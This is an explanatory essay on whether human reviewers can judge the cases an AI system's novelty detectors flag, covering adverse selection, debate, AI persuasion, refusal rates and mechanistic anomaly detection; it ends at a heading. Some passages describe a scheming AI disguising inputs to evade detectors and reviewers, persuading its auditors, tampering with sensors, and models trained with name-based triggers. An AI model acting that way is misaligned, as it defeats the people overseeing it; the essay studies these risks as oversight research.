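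$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The left side is the uncertainty of the models' average prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models, and the second measures how much they disagree.

Suppose four models give a yes/no verdict. If each gives "yes" a probability of 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it comes from each model's own uncertainty. If two are certain of "yes" and two are certain of "no", the total is still one bit, but all of it comes from disagreement between the models. One would expect the first pattern when the picture itself is ambiguous, such as a blur halfway between a 5 and a 7, and a person will probably struggle with it too. The second is more likely when the training data didn't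 settle the answer, as might happen with a conversation in Swahili, which a Swahili speaker may find easy to judge. A detector that responds only to disagreement should therefore send reviewers easier cases than one that responds to total uncertainty.

The evidence for this remedy is discouraging. Karamcheti and colleagues tested a method called BALD, which selects inputs by disagreement, estimated by running one model repeatedly with different parts switched off. BALD still preferred the unlearnable questions. Disagreement also shrinks as the models receive more data of the familiar kind. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that with unlimited data it would disappear, although foreign inputs would still exist. In their experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the detector got worse as the training set grew. With more training, a detector could therefore stop flagging inputs that people would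 find easy to judge.

### When a system passes scans to doctors

In medicine, a system could read the scans on which it is confident and pass the rest to a doctor. The doctor would then receive an unusually hard set only if the scans that are difficult for the system also tend to be difficult for doctors.

Suppose a doctor would misread 100 of 1,000 scans, and the system hands over the 200 it is least certain about. The table shows three possibilities.

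| Overlap in difficulty | Doctor's errors on the 200 | Doctor's accuracy on the 200 | Doctor's accuracy on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and system mostly struggle with different scans | 10 | 95% | 89% |
| The two are unrelated | 20 | 90% | 90% |
| Half of the doctor's hard scans are among the 200 | 50 | 75% | 94% |

The doctor's skill is the same in every row. In the last row, a hospital that assumed the doctor's usual 90% accuracy would expect 20 errors on the deferred scans, but the doctor would make 50.

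Passing on the scans could still be right. If the system alone would make 80 errors on those 200 scans, the doctor's 50 would be 30 fewer. If the system would make only 30, passing them on adds 20 errors. Adverse selection is about whether the doctor does worse on these scans than on others, but the decision to defer depends on whether the doctor does better than the system on these scans. A company could therefore find strong adverse selection among its flags and still be right to use human reviewers, if the system does even worse on the same inputs.

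Clinicians who knew that an AI system had withheld its prediction produced more false negatives, so low accuracy on deferred scans may come partly from knowing about the deferral. To measure how hard the scans are, a hospital would have to show them to doctors without telling them that the AI had deferred.

### The mirrored diamond and the mirrored patient

A detector's distance can also be a poor guide to what people care about. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and has learned to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" During training, the diamond lay in many positions, but not all possible ones. If it is later a few centimetres to the left, the system should answer with confidence. If some strange process turned the diamond into its mirror image, the answer should probably still be yes, since the owner would have no reason to object.

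Now suppose another system plans operations and has learned to answer "Is the patient healthy?" A patient who has moved slightly on the table is no cause for alarm either. But a plan that turned the patient into a mirror image would be fatal. The proteins and sugars in living things have a handedness, like gloves, so the patient's reflected enzymes would no longer fit the molecules in ordinary food, and the patient would starve.

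The geometric change is the same in both cases, and whether a detector flags it depends on how its features represent handedness. If handedness never varied in training but the network still represents it, the Mahalanobis formula divides by a tiny variance and gives both reflections very large distances. If the network ignores handedness, neither reflection changes the score. Many image classifiers probably ignore it, because developers train them on randomly flipped pictures, as Du and colleagues did. Either way, the detector treats the two reflections alike, although only one of them matters.

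A developer could try to give more weight to the features that matter. Li, Lu and colleagues tested a version of this with Mahalanobis distance. They kept only the directions in activation space that best distinguished familiar pictures from a particular foreign collection, which improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one collection could make detection worse on others. A developer would already have to know that handedness matters for patients to give it a large weight for them and a small one for diamonds. A detector that flagged only the changes people care about would need much of the knowledge that the concept mapping was supposed to capture.

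Flagging every reflection and letting a person dismiss the harmless ones would be safer. For the diamond, that takes a few seconds. But an advanced system's plans may be new in thousands of ways, and if developers block every plan until someone has checked each new feature, less cautious competitors will have the more useful product.

Flagging the reflected patient would not guarantee a good decision either. Some healthy people are born with their internal organs reflected, and a surgeon who remembered this might confidently approve the plan. But those people's molecules are not reflected, as this patient's are, and an ordinary scan would not draw attention to the difference. That surgeon could not judge the input, though a biochemist might see the problem immediately.

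### Unjudgeable inputs that raise no flag

Flags may also include too few of the inputs people cannot judge, because detectors miss many unusual inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues tested 14 image models at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs. On average, detectors based on uncertainty let through more than 60% of photographs from new classes. The same kind of detector did worse with a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 96.3% accurate on familiar examples, but the detector missed over 90% of the examples from each of two other collections.

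People would find many of these missed inputs easy. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar picture only 53.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, so their activations overlapped. The overlap shrinks only slowly as models get larger. Even the largest model left an error of more than 5% on the hardest collection, and no detector that uses the same features can remove that error.

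Inputs that people cannot judge need not lie far from the training data. Suppose a detector measures a single quantity whose average is 0 and standard deviation is 1 for inputs people can judge. It flags anything more than 2.58 away from 0, which is 1% of those inputs. If the inputs people cannot judge have an average of 2 and the same spread, the detector flags 28% of them, so it strongly favors flagging inputs people cannot judge. If they have an average of 0 and half the spread, it flags fewer than one in a million of them, and people could judge nearly all the flagged inputs.

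Whether selection is advantageous or adverse can depend on who reviews the flags. Feng and colleagues' monitors flagged almost all of the harmless Swahili conversations and almost none of the insecure code. Selection between those two sets would be strongly advantageous for a reviewer who reads Swahili but can't program, and strongly adverse for a programmer who knows no Swahili and has no translation tool.

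Some inputs may be hard both to detect and to judge because neither the detector nor the reviewer can see the fact that determines the right answer. The loan applications made after a large employer closes and the hacked video of a cat are both examples. A detector with access to the AI system's internal activations might still catch the video, but one that examines only the picture has no evidence of the hack.

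Deliberate concealment would strengthen this effect. A person who writes malicious code, or an AI system capable of scheming, might have reason to avoid both flags and suspicion, most effectively by making the input look familiar to the detector and harmless to a reviewer. This would resemble Akerlof's market more closely than the other cases do, because someone with private knowledge would be choosing which inputs reach the reviewer. Unlike the owners of bad cars, this person would try to keep the worst inputs away from inspection.

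### A test for selection

A direct test would compare human accuracy on flagged inputs with human accuracy on a random sample of unflagged ones. Lower accuracy on the flagged inputs would point to adverse selection, and higher accuracy to advantageous selection. The reviewers should have the same time and tools for both groups and should not know which inputs were flagged. The correct answers must come from a source other than the reviewers, because scoring against their majority verdict would count a mistake that most of them share as correct.

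Several people should review each input, because average accuracy doesn't show whether errors are concentrated on a few inputs. Reviewers might average 96% accuracy on flagged inputs because each one is slightly difficult. They would get the same average if 92% of the flagged inputs were trivial and the other 8% were yes/no questions on which they could only guess. With ten reviewers per input, the second pattern would show up as a small set of inputs with about as many wrong answers as right ones.

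If $a_1$ is accuracy on flagged inputs and $a_0$ is accuracy on unflagged ones, the number of inputs needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[a_1(1-a_1)+a_0(1-a_0)\big]}{(a_0-a_1)^2}.$$

In the earlier invented example with a million inputs, reviewers err on about 4.1% of flagged inputs and 2.0% of unflagged ones. With one answer per input, a test needs about 1,100 inputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could afford that. But the detector misses only 100 unjudgeable inputs, scattered among about 979,000 others, so a random sample of 1,100 unflagged inputs would probably contain none of them. The test could therefore show that unjudgeable inputs are more common among flagged inputs without giving a useful estimate of how many the detector missed.

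The independent answers are harder to get. Investigators have several ways to get them, all of which work best on ordinary inputs. They can make inputs whose answers they already know, as Feng and colleagues did when they translated conversations they knew to be safe. They can wait for the outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. Or they can ask people with more time or expertise, as Shankar and colleagues did when they consulted a judge of dog shows.

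None of these is much help with an advanced system's unfamiliar plan. The outcome may come only after the harm has happened, and there may be no outcome if nobody carries out the plan. Experts can settle cases that are too hard for ordinary reviewers, but not cases that are too hard for everyone. Investigators can create some inputs that are hard for reviewers but easy for themselves, for example by hiding a known flaw in a long program. But people can only plant flaws they can think of, so accuracy on planted flaws may not predict accuracy on the flaws in a plan that only an AI system could have produced. Where a value is still underdefined, there is no correct answer to find.

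Leaving out the inputs whose answers nobody can establish can make adverse selection very hard to detect. Suppose, in the same invented example, investigators can settle the answer for 99% of the judgeable inputs but only 10% of the unjudgeable ones, and they discard the rest. The measured error rate on flagged inputs falls from 4.1% to 2.2%, while the rate on unflagged inputs stays at 2.0%. To detect the remaining difference, they would need nearly 70,000 inputs in each group, which is more than three times as many as the detector flags in a million inputs.

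## Whether help can bring a flagged case within human judgement

A reviewer who can't judge an input alone may be able to judge it with help. For example, an hour with a biochemist might be enough to save the mirrored patient. Whether help would also work for an advanced system's plan depends on why the reviewer can't judge it. The reviewer may not understand the plan, may confidently misunderstand it, or may understand it fully when nobody has settled how the concept applies.

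### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's own concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, taught itself the game without human examples and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. They then tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

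AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring how the game might continue. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the network's activations after $t$ moves of a preferred and a rejected continuation, they looked for a direction $v$ such that

$$v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and that used as few of the network's features as possible. Such a direction stands for something the preferred plan has more of, such as active pieces. The researchers kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A test of whether the concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones removed another 27.1% of the rest. Fewer than 2 in 100 survived.

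In one of the resulting puzzles, most players would use a rook to press the attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This gives the opponent time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts in words or told the players which puzzles belonged together.

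| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since four players is a small sample and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Seeing AlphaZero's moves may also simply have encouraged the players to look for strange ones.

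This supports Wentworth's view that people can learn concepts they lack, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable, although many of the rejected ones may have been familiar or applied to only one position. After the lesson, some of the best players in the world still missed 27 of the 51 new puzzles.

The answer key also came from AlphaZero, so a puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move. That's reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero wins its games and anyone can check the result. But a reviewer who learned to see an unfamiliar plan the way the AI that designed it does would agree with the AI more often, and might be no better at noticing when it was wrong.

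### A question nobody thought to ask

Teaching wouldn't help the person in Wentworth's fusion generator example, who never thinks to ask about bombs. Byrnes at first thought the point was that the AI that designed the generator knew about the bombs and said nothing because nobody asked. Wentworth replied that the AI is not essential to the story, because an inventor working alone in a garage could make the same mistake.

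Byrnes thinks ordinary measures would reduce the problem. Inventors could take courses on anticipating unintended consequences, go through structured interviews, or have a red team look for faults in their designs. He doesn't expect these measures to solve the problem completely, and he doesn't think an AI could either, because no AI will be omniscient.

In this case, the reviewer hasn't thought of the right question, but may easily follow the answer once someone asks it. An AI assistant could help a confidently mistaken reviewer judge the case by asking, "Could anyone build a bomb with this?" Asking a question is a much smaller task than teaching a new concept, but it only works if the assistant thinks of the question and has no reason to withhold it.

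### Judging with an AI's help

Recent experiments on assisted judgement have had mixed results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in fields where people were unlikely to know anything relevant that the AI model didn't. In one, people consulted a model, and the other tested further simple strategies. Neither found an overall advantage for the assisted groups. The researchers also knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a more elaborate method than by openly consulting a modern frontier model.

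One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested it on disputed factual claims. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that each imitated a person with a particular background and set of beliefs about COVID-19. The results favoured human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used ten scientific and technological discoveries that require expert knowledge, chosen so that neither the human nor the AI judges would already know the answers.

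An accuracy of 70% is useful if the alternative is a coin toss, but about three in ten of the resulting training labels would be wrong. In addition, the researchers already knew the answers to these questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work that compared oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, debate succeeded most often, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

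It's possible to see why plain consultation is hard to beat. Suppose an AI argues for one answer to a yes/no question and is right with probability $h$. The reviewer accepts a correct argument with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$, and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The label is then correct with probability

$$ha + (1-h)(1-b).$$

In an invented example, a sceptical reviewer accepts 60% of correct arguments and 20% of wrong ones, while a trusting reviewer accepts 95% of correct arguments and 90% of wrong ones.

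| How often the AI is right | Sceptical reviewer's accuracy | Trusting reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86.5% |
| 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 52.5% |

The sceptic is much better at telling good arguments from bad ones but does worse than the other reviewer whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, neither reviewer does as well as the AI alone. Scepticism helps when the AI is often wrong. This fits the experiments that *Confirmation bias* cites as favourable to debate, in which the AI consultants argued for the correct answer only half the time.

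A flag means that the system's usual reliability may not apply, so nobody knows which row of the table a flagged input belongs to. A reviewer who has learned to trust the AI on ordinary inputs may also trust it on the inputs where trust is least justified.

### When an explanation persuades too well

An explanation that helps people recognise a correct answer may also help them accept a wrong one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are by asking people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. Most conversations took about 15 minutes.

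Ordinary people moved opinions 4.7 points more than a neutral chat on another subject did. Winners of a persuasion tournament moved them 7.2 points, and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

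These experiments measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved towards the truth, and views on public policy usually can't be marked right or wrong. The researchers also told the AI to persuade by giving information, so some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. But reviewers judge better only if the gap between $a$ and $b$ in the formula widens, and a more persuasive AI could raise both without widening it.

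Persuasion is especially risky for relabelling because it can replace an honest "I don't know" with a wrong label. Suppose reviewers working alone would answer "I don't know" for 60 of 100 flagged inputs, label 35 correctly and get 5 wrong. If an AI that is right 85% of the time convinces them every time, correct labels rise from 35 to 85 and wrong labels from 5 to 15. If wrong labels do much more harm than missing ones, the reviewers might have done better without help. An AI with a motive to mislead could also choose which 15 they get wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that misaligned systems could sway the people who audit them.

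The study also suggests a partial remedy. The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. A company could limit its AI's explanations in the same way. But a reviewer learning an unfamiliar concept may need a long explanation, and the limit would shorten honest explanations as well as misleading ones. Prior knowledge gave only a little protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew relatively more.

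### Whether emulated minds matter

Byrnes's example of the em, or emulated mind, is hard to judge for a different reason. You could know exactly what an em is and how it works and still not know whether your concern for people should extend to it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sees this as a normal part of philosophy. People propose a principle that fits their intuitions about familiar cases, try it on unusual cases, and then revise either the principle or the intuitions. For some questions, such as whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable, there may be no objectively correct way to do this. We may still care a great deal that the answer comes from our own way of reflecting, even if we can't describe how we reflect. Different people may also reflect differently, in which case there will be more than one answer.

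This affects whether a reviewer's verdict on ems counts as a judgement, because a judgement needs a correct label $y^*(x)$ to be compared with. If there is a fact about what this reviewer would conclude after enough careful thought, that conclusion could serve as $y^*(x)$. More time, better arguments and a few philosophy papers would then bring the case within human judgement, much as a translation program does for inputs in Swahili.

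A developer could partly test whether reviewers are finding an answer or making a new decision. One group could first compare an em to a patient whose failing neurons doctors have replaced one by one, and another could first compare it to a recording of a dead relative. Each group would then consider the other comparison and discuss both for as long as it liked. If the groups converged, it would be reasonable to treat their answer as something they had found out. If their verdicts still depended on which comparison came first, they would have made a new decision.

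A new decision still has value, since courts and legislatures often have to extend old concepts to new cases, but it needs to be treated differently from a fact. If the developer records it as an ordinary label, the system may generalise from it confidently to other kinds of digital mind. The developer could instead record who made the decision and why, and allow later reviewers to change it.

Asking an AI to predict the verdict, as Wentworth suggests, doesn't avoid the problem. Byrnes objects that if the AI's model of human reasoning always reached good verdicts, the rest of the system would be redundant, and if it sometimes reached bad ones, the rest of the system might not detect them. And if the human verdict depends on which comparison is made first, somebody has to choose the order for the model too.

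One reason not to worry too much, according to Carlsmith, is that the features that make a case borderline often make it matter less. Someone who values life may not be able to say whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but probably doesn't need to. Brain emulations might be an exception, since they could have much of what people value in each other and there could be a great many of them.

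He considers manipulation a more urgent exception. Advanced AI systems will be able to influence the people who work with them, including in ways those people can't follow, and the systems will have to extend our concept of manipulation to those cases in ways we would endorse. This limits every kind of help with flagged inputs. If an AI teaches a reviewer a new concept and the reviewer then approves the plan, someone has to judge whether the teaching was fair, which could be as hard as judging the plan.

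### Systems that choose when to ask

Armstrong hopes to change which cases reach people. A system that detected when something didn't fit could stop and call a person. If it could also identify which features mattered, it could give the person the right context and request help only when a human answer would be most useful. He expects early versions to generalise less well than people, which would be a good reason for them to keep people informed and in control.

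An ordinary detector can't make that choice, because it scores only how unfamiliar an input is. The system would also need to predict how well a person would do. Suppose the system is 60% likely to be right about each of two equally unfamiliar inputs, and a reviewer would be right 95% of the time about the first and 50% about the second. The detector flags both or neither. A system that followed Armstrong's plan would ask the reviewer only about the first. Selection would then be advantageous, with $u$ below $j$, but the system would still need another way to handle the second input.

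So far this is only a research plan. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes experiments showing that even the simpler task of knowing when to ask can be hard. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an AI agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the wall.

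Anyone who knows the game could see the mistake immediately, so asking for help should work best in this kind of case. The researchers let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. An ensemble and a method that draws a boundary around familiar inputs did no better than asking at random. Two simpler rules did best, though only moderately well. One asked when the agent had no strong preference for any action, and the other asked with a fixed probability at each moment. The second rule worked because a lost agent wanders for longer and so gets more chances to ask. It would be much less useful if pursuing the wrong goal did immediate harm.

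Plaut and his collaborators also proved that asking for help can work in principle, even where a single mistake may be impossible to undo. Let $Q(T)$ be the number of requests an agent makes in $T$ steps, and $R(T)$ the total reward by which it falls short of the mentor. They designed an agent for which

$$\frac{Q(T)}{T} \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{R(T)}{T} \to 0$$

as $T$ grows. The agent therefore asks less and less often and ends up doing nearly as well as the mentor. The proof requires the agent to measure perfectly how similar a new situation is to earlier ones, and assumes that what it has learned in one situation carries over to similar ones.

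The guarantee is also limited by the mentor's judgement. If the mentor approves fusion generators without thinking of bombs, the agent will learn to do much the same. The theorem shows how an agent can match its mentor while asking few questions, but it doesn't solve the problem of questions the mentor can't answer.

### Refusing to act

When nobody can judge an input, the system can decline to act on it. Byrnes worries that such a system might do nothing useful, and a calculation for long tasks supports this. If a project has 200 steps and the system has an independent 1% chance of refusing each one, it will finish only about 13% of its projects. To finish about 82%, it would have to refuse each step with a chance of no more than 0.1%.

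Results from current systems are more encouraging. Plaut reports an experiment with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved outside tools. A prompt told the models to quit if they could not rule out harm or did not know enough to act safely. Another model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Average safety was 0.40 higher with this prompt than with the standard one, and average helpfulness was only 0.03 lower. Some of the improvement may have come from the mention of safety rather than the option to quit, a possibility the researchers did not test with a safety prompt that lacked that option.

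Quitting had little downside because most of these tasks apparently didn't require anything the models flagged as too risky. The AGI Byrnes has in mind would have reason to quit far more often, so the same rule could stop most of its work.

An agent can also be cautious without refusing everything unfamiliar. In another result that Plaut describes, an agent can either follow its trained policy or take a safe action that earns nothing. It tries the policy in situations slightly beyond the familiar ones, takes the safe action further out, and gradually learns where the policy still works. Over time, its average shortfall from the best possible choices shrinks towards zero without a mentor. But the agent has to see how well each attempt turned out, and the proof assumes that outcomes don't suddenly become much worse as situations become less familiar, which they do in the case of the mirrored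 patient. Armstrong also points out that, for values, there may be no outcome to learn from.

There also has to be a safe fallback. Waymo's taxis stopped when they were unsure about dark traffic signals. Stopping is sensible for one car at one junction, but together the stopped taxis blocked the streets.

### Discarding an episode without understanding it

A developer may be able to reject a flagged case without knowing what it means. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed doing this with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual reasons behind a model's output, even when the input looks ordinary. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. The developer collects cases in which the diamond appears safe because it is, and finds an explanation of how the model arrives at that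 prediction. If the model later predicts a safe-looking diamond for some other reason, the detector flags the case.

This could catch the hacked video of a cat, where a reviewer would see nothing wrong. It would also let the developer discard a plan without learning how it deceives the cameras. The system could still do things no human understands without raising a flag, as long as the diamond looked safe for the usual reason. This partly answers Byrnes's worry about paralysis.

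However, no one can guarantee that all the training cases are good ones. ARC therefore assumes only that bad reasons account for at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of them. If reason $k$ accounts for the appearance of safety in a share $p_k$ of cases, a set of reasons $S$ could be the complete set of good ones when

$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_k p_k.$$

The detector flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain it. Suppose there are three reasons, with shares of 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%, and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Every set must include the two common reasons, so the detector doesn't flag inputs that depend only on those. A set can leave out the rarest reason, so the detector flags any input that depends on it, whether the input involves sensor tampering or an unusual but harmless way for a diamond to stay put.

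A detector may also flag good ideas. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, it may flag an AI's clever defence against a robber as readily as a fake diamond. ARC suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both respond to the diamond being safe, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. A detector might be able to tell whether the two readings share a cause. ARC put this idea aside for the time being because it didn't yet have an adequate definition of an explanation.

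ARC also acknowledges that flagging may not be enough. Normally a developer could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. But sometimes even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe, or there may be no way to supervise the case adequately after the flag.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried simpler methods of flagging episodes, which could then be investigated or discarded. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name like "Bob". They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could identify those with Bob-like names among harder questions with new names.

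The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen Bob-like case scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen Alice-like one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On five kinds of arithmetic, the average over detectors ranged from 0.86 to 0.97. On judging the sentiment of a text, it was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. On the populations of cities, it was 0.91 for Mistral but 0.49 for Llama, although an accidental reversal of the right answers between the easy and hard questions makes that comparison less reliable. Some of the other poor results on Llama are not evidence against the detectors, because Llama had never learned to behave differently for the two sets of names.

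No detector worked on every task with both models. Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so running several of them may add little. Overall, the results were worse on Llama, the more capable model, but two models are too few to show a trend. Unlike the inputs that worry Byrnes, these questions had answers a person could look up or calculate.

An average score may not show how many normal episodes a developer would have to discard to catch the anomalous ones. Johnston and colleagues got an average of about 0.82 using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that discards 1% of normal episodes would catch only about 15% of the anomalous ones. To catch half of them, the developer would have to discard about 10% of normal episodes. That might be an acceptable loss of training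 data, but in a live system the same threshold would block about one in ten normal actions.

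## What kinds of novelty advanced AI will mostly meet

How often reviewers will need help depends partly on where unfamiliar inputs come from. Some come from events in the world, such as a company launching a new product, a chatbot gaining users who write in Swahili, or a power failure knocking out a city's traffic signals. AI systems produce others, such as proofs, designs, code, plans and messages between agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own).

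World-supplied novelty usually reaches people as well as machines, so somebody has probably already used the new product or driven through the dark junction. But an AI system's new proof may be unlike anything people have seen. AI-made novelty can also grow faster, because an AI company can get more proofs or code by buying more computing power, while a city has only so many power failures a year. The optimistic view fits world-supplied novelty best and the two-region argument fits AI-made novelty best, so the disagreement between them is partly about which kind will be more common.

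### What people ask AI systems to do

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), an Economic Index report, studied how people used Claude during a week in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the sample contained a million conversations, and usage was becoming more varied but simpler. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic Economic Index shows Claude usage diversifying across lower wage tasks* reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website, down from 24% three months earlier. People were asking more about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. Anthropic considers this normal, because later adopters use a technology for a wider range of things.

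This supports the optimistic view, since an ordinary reviewer could judge most of the new requests. Most of Sheahan's examples from ChatGPT were also mundane. The unauthorised actions by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026 were plainly wrong to anyone who saw them, but they were hard to notice.

However, the usage figures count conversations, not flags. A model trained on much of the web has read a great deal about football and leaking taps, so these questions may raise hardly any flags. Suppose 99% of conversations are ordinary, and a detector flags 0.1% of those and 20% of the rest. About two thirds of the flags would then come from the unusual 1%.

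Counting conversations also doesn't show how much work each one produces, which could be a sentence about a tap or thousands of lines of code. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) introduced a classifier that labels the output of each conversation. Its labels could help show how much AI-made work people request, but a developer would still need to know how much of that work detectors flag and whether reviewers could judge it.

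### Why optimisation leads to extreme cases

A system that searches for the best design keeps the highest-scoring of many candidates. The winner is usually extreme in whatever the score rewards. Suppose a property of the candidates, such as lightness, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a detector flags anything more than 2.58 from the average. The detector would flag 1% of randomly chosen candidates.

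| Candidates searched | Average value of the best one | Chance that the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | Almost 100% |

Every row uses the same candidates and the same detector, so the flag rate rises only because a longer search selects a more extreme candidate.

Even a slight preference can produce an extreme plan. Suppose a planner has 100 hours to divide between two projects, one worth 3 units per hour and the other worth 2.9. The highest-scoring plan spends all 100 hours on the first project. If people also wanted some progress on both, but nobody included that in the score, the second project would still get no time.

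But an extreme case isn't always hard to judge. Anyone can see that the plan neglects the second project. Developers can also limit how far a system searches or reward it for staying close to what people would do. And some results that take an enormous search to find are easy to check. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, settled two open problems in graph theory by finding counterexamples. A mathematician can often check a counterexample without knowing how it was found, whereas checking a long proof means following the whole argument.

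### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

The largest test so far of whether people can judge AI-made work began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. The manuscripts claimed progress on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the manuscripts. The group has not endorsed the findings.

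OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

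These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that counts only the problems people have found so far. An expert looking at the right line can easily judge a sign error, but somebody first has to find that line among hundreds of manuscripts. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported that about 42% of the main results had proofs that a computer could check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

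Experts also disagreed about how readable the manuscripts were. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said the papers he had looked at cited other authors better. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of their own favourite problems.

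*Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) gives an example of how long it can take to understand such a proof. After GPT-6 Astra found a proof of a conjecture on 27 September, Constantin Kogler, a researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting it. OpenAI's release then included a proof of the same conjecture. Four hours later, Kogler posted his own paper, which he says is much better.

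If each of the 372 problems took two specialists ten days, the total would be 7,440 working days, or about 30 years of one person's work. OpenAI says the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians can share the work, and many of the proofs may be easier than Kogler's. But only a few people may be able to judge a given result, and OpenAI could produce another batch before they finish.

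The way OpenAI chose the results could also increase the share that are wrong. Suppose the model correctly solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,700. If the company published every convincing proof, 37 of the 337 would be wrong, or 11%. Checks that remove obvious failures leave behind the errors that are hardest to see. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders estimate the size of this effect.

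### What a Lean proof settles

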